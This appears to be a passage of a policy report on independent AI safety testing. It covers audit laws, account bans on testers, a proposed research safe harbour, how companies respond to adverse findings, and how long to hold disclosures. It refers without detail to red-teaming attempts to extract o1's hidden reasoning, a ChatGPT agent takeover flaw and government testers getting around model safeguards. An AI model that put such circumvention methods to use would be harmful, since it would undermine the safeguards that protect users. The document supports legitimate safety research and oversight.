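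Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to the board committee. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it does not promise to make any results public. A company could meet all four commitments without disclosing any adverse finding beyond its board. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

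Two proposals would do that, and they treat publication differently. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. An earlier draft had the auditors report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The version in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) goes further and requires publication of a redacted audit report. The report would also go to the US attorney general and to any state attorneys general who opted in. The value of the published report would depend heavily on who redacted it. In September the bill was still in committee, and one of its sponsors hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

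Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. It would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would publish reports on new models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither account mentions a duty to publish the evaluators' findings. A fast private warning to the government is useful, and may be better than a public one when an attack is imminent. But the 72-hour requirement would not cover the more ordinary finding that a company's safety claims are exaggerated.

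### Testing without permission

A researcher who buys access like any other customer has signed no publication agreement, but the company's *terms of use* still apply. These usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which many safety tests involve. The company can close the researcher's account, and in principle it can sue for breach of contract. Models that anyone can download are much easier to study, because nobody can cut off access to a copy on the researcher's own computer.

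The best-known dispute concerned Amazon. In January 2019 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of commercial software that labels faces as male or female. Amazon's Rekognition mislabeled about 31 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Amazon was selling it to police forces at the time.

In blog posts, Amazon attacked the audit's methods. It said that labelling a face's gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police use the software for. It also said the researchers had tested an old version, and that its own tests of a newer one showed no significant difference between ethnic groups. The tasks do differ, though a large gap in accuracy on one was a good reason to check the other. The objection about the version was weaker, since customers were using that version when the researchers tested it. That April, dozens of AI researchers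 signed a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, so the audit was at most one cause.

Amazon's response was mostly legitimate. The company made specific objections in public, and it neither sued nor got the paper withdrawn. But the authors, then a student and a recent graduate, had to defend their work against one of the largest companies in the world.

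AI companies have closed, or threatened to close, the accounts of users who probed their models. The artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films, and Midjourney closed his account and then its replacements. Southen was testing for copyright infringement, not safety, but a company can ban a safety tester in the same way. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users that they could lose access if they kept trying to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems, received the warning and complained that it hindered safety testing. OpenAI had a commercial reason for the warning, because competitors could have used the reasoning to train their own models.

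Companies have also continued to attack the methods of outside tests. In April 2025 Wall Street Journal reporters found that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to children. Meta said the tests were so manufactured that they were "hypothetical", but it then changed the product.

No AI developer appears to have sued anyone over a safety test of its model. The nearest case is from social media, where X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the campaign group reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged, among other things, that the group had broken its terms of use by collecting posts automatically, but it did not claim defamation. It sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP law and wrote that it was about punishing the group for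 its speech. X appealed.

An AI company could copy the approach, though this is conjecture. A contract claim is attractive to a manufacturer because it does not require proof that the finding is false. The protection American courts gave scientific conclusions in *ONY* and *Pacira* would not clearly apply, because those cases concerned what the researchers had said, not how they had obtained their data.

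### The proposed safe harbour

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour* for AI testing, and more than 350 people signed a letter in support. In the legal part of the proposal, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. In the technical part, it promises not to close researchers' accounts, or at least to offer them a proper appeal. Software companies had long offered something similar to people who look for security holes.

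Companies reasonably worry that they can't tell researchers from malicious users, since a scientist who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent to see whether it refuses types the same words as a poisoner. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance. That would work well for professors but rather badly for unaffiliated testers, who find many of the flaws.

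What governments and companies have adopted so far is patchy:

- The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. Tests for bias or harmful advice may not count as security research, and the policy does not bind companies.
- The US Copyright Office refused in 2024 to exempt AI safety testing from a ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which it could not change.
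- HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It protects a researcher only if the company that owns the system adopts it.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has the strongest terms. Companies that sign its safety chapter give some outside evaluators free access and promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing. They may not delay publication by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself increase a serious risk.

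OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The code sets a fixed limit on delay, which many drug trial contracts lacked. But it protects evaluators whom the company has accepted, so someone like Figueroa, who tests from an ordinary account, may not be protected.

### What companies do with published findings

Most companies don't need to suppress a finding they can ignore. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluations of leading AI models by governments, academics and other outside testers. These evaluations contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse and concerned a credible safety hazard by the developers' published standards.

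The team then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. It counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. It found no response to 154 of the 179 (86 percent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

The 86 percent figure may include findings that companies acted on, because a developer can fix a flaw without announcing it or saying who found it. Sometimes a developer should keep a fix quiet, because an announcement can show attackers where to look. Companies act on some findings. In 2025, for example, researchers found a way to take over another user's ChatGPT agent half the time, as CyberScoop reported, and OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws within a day. The study shows that outsiders usually can't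 tell whether a company has acted, but it can't measure suppression, because it started from published evaluations.

AI has produced few open fights over publication, perhaps partly because companies have less to lose from a bad evaluation. St. Jude Medical demanded a retraction because its share price and doctors' confidence in it were at stake. An AI company that expects neither a recall nor a loss of customers has less reason to send a lawyer's letter. If a law made the right to sell a model depend on an outside test, companies would have more reason to contest bad results.

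### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

The table separates what has happened from what might.

| Mechanism | What has happened with AI | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Companies have held vetoes and used redactions | A veto may have stopped a finding that nobody could disclose |
| Complaints to journals | No known case | Likely to stay rare |
| Lawsuits over findings | No known case over a safety test | A claim for breach of terms is likelier than libel |
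| Notice before an official warning | No US law like section 6(b) covers AI | A future AI law could copy it |
| Confidentiality claims | Companies have removed evidence from evaluators' reports | They could also resist release of the Commission's evaluations |
| Political pressure on agencies | The White House stopped CAISI's reports, with no sign that a company asked | A developer could threaten to leave voluntary testing |
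| Loss of access | Companies have closed accounts and left testers out | Fear of this may already soften reports |

Complaints to journals matter less in AI because researchers rarely wait for a journal to publish their results. They post preprints, and evaluators such as METR publish on their own websites. A company that wants a result withdrawn has to persuade the researchers themselves.

Delay probably matters more for AI than it did for most of the older products, because AI developers replace their models far more quickly. Diesel engines had changed little in the year before the miners study came out, and the Rock 'n Play was on sale for almost a decade. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Opus did not directly replace Mythos, but suppose a developer did replace a model on that schedule. A tester with early access could have an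 adverse finding ready on release day. A tester who started on release day and needed 20 working days would finish after the model had been replaced.

| | Finding ready | After a 15-day hold | After a 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester with early access | 1 September | 16 September | 30 November |
| Tester who starts at release | 29 September | 14 October | 28 December |

The usual notice period under section 6(b) is 15 days. In software security, people who find a flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before describing it publicly. A tester with early access would publish the warning six days before the replacement model comes out under a 15-day hold, and ten weeks after it under a 90-day hold. A tester without early access would publish after the replacement even with no hold. If the replacement took three months instead of three weeks, a 90-day hold would still cover nearly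 all of the tested model's time as the newest version.

A finding published after a newer model is released can still be useful, because many customers stay on the older model and the new one often has the same faults. But the company can respond, as Amazon did, that the test is out of date, and the tester then has to start again with the new model.

A company can get much of the same effect without a hold by leaving little time for testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days with its Astra model before release, but that SecureBio got four. Under the evaluators' own standard, 20 are often necessary. SecureBio cut back its assessment. When testers have no time to look for a flaw, there is no record of a dispute over it, and the company may only have been trying to meet its launch date.

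Some details of a safety test could be dangerous to publish, as with the research methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report. A full account of how a safeguard fails can serve as instructions for defeating it. If NIST had published all 139 methods before the companies had fixed anything, it would have helped people who wanted to misuse the systems. This danger justifies withholding the method but rarely the result. In 2025, for example, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but it did not publish the prompts that worked.

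How long an evaluator should keep a detail secret depends on what it is. An evaluator can publish a method for taking over someone's AI agent once the company has fixed the flaw, because the method is then harmless. A model's correct answer to a question about making a virus more contagious stays dangerous even after the model is withdrawn, but the evaluator can keep the answer private indefinitely and still report that the model gave it.
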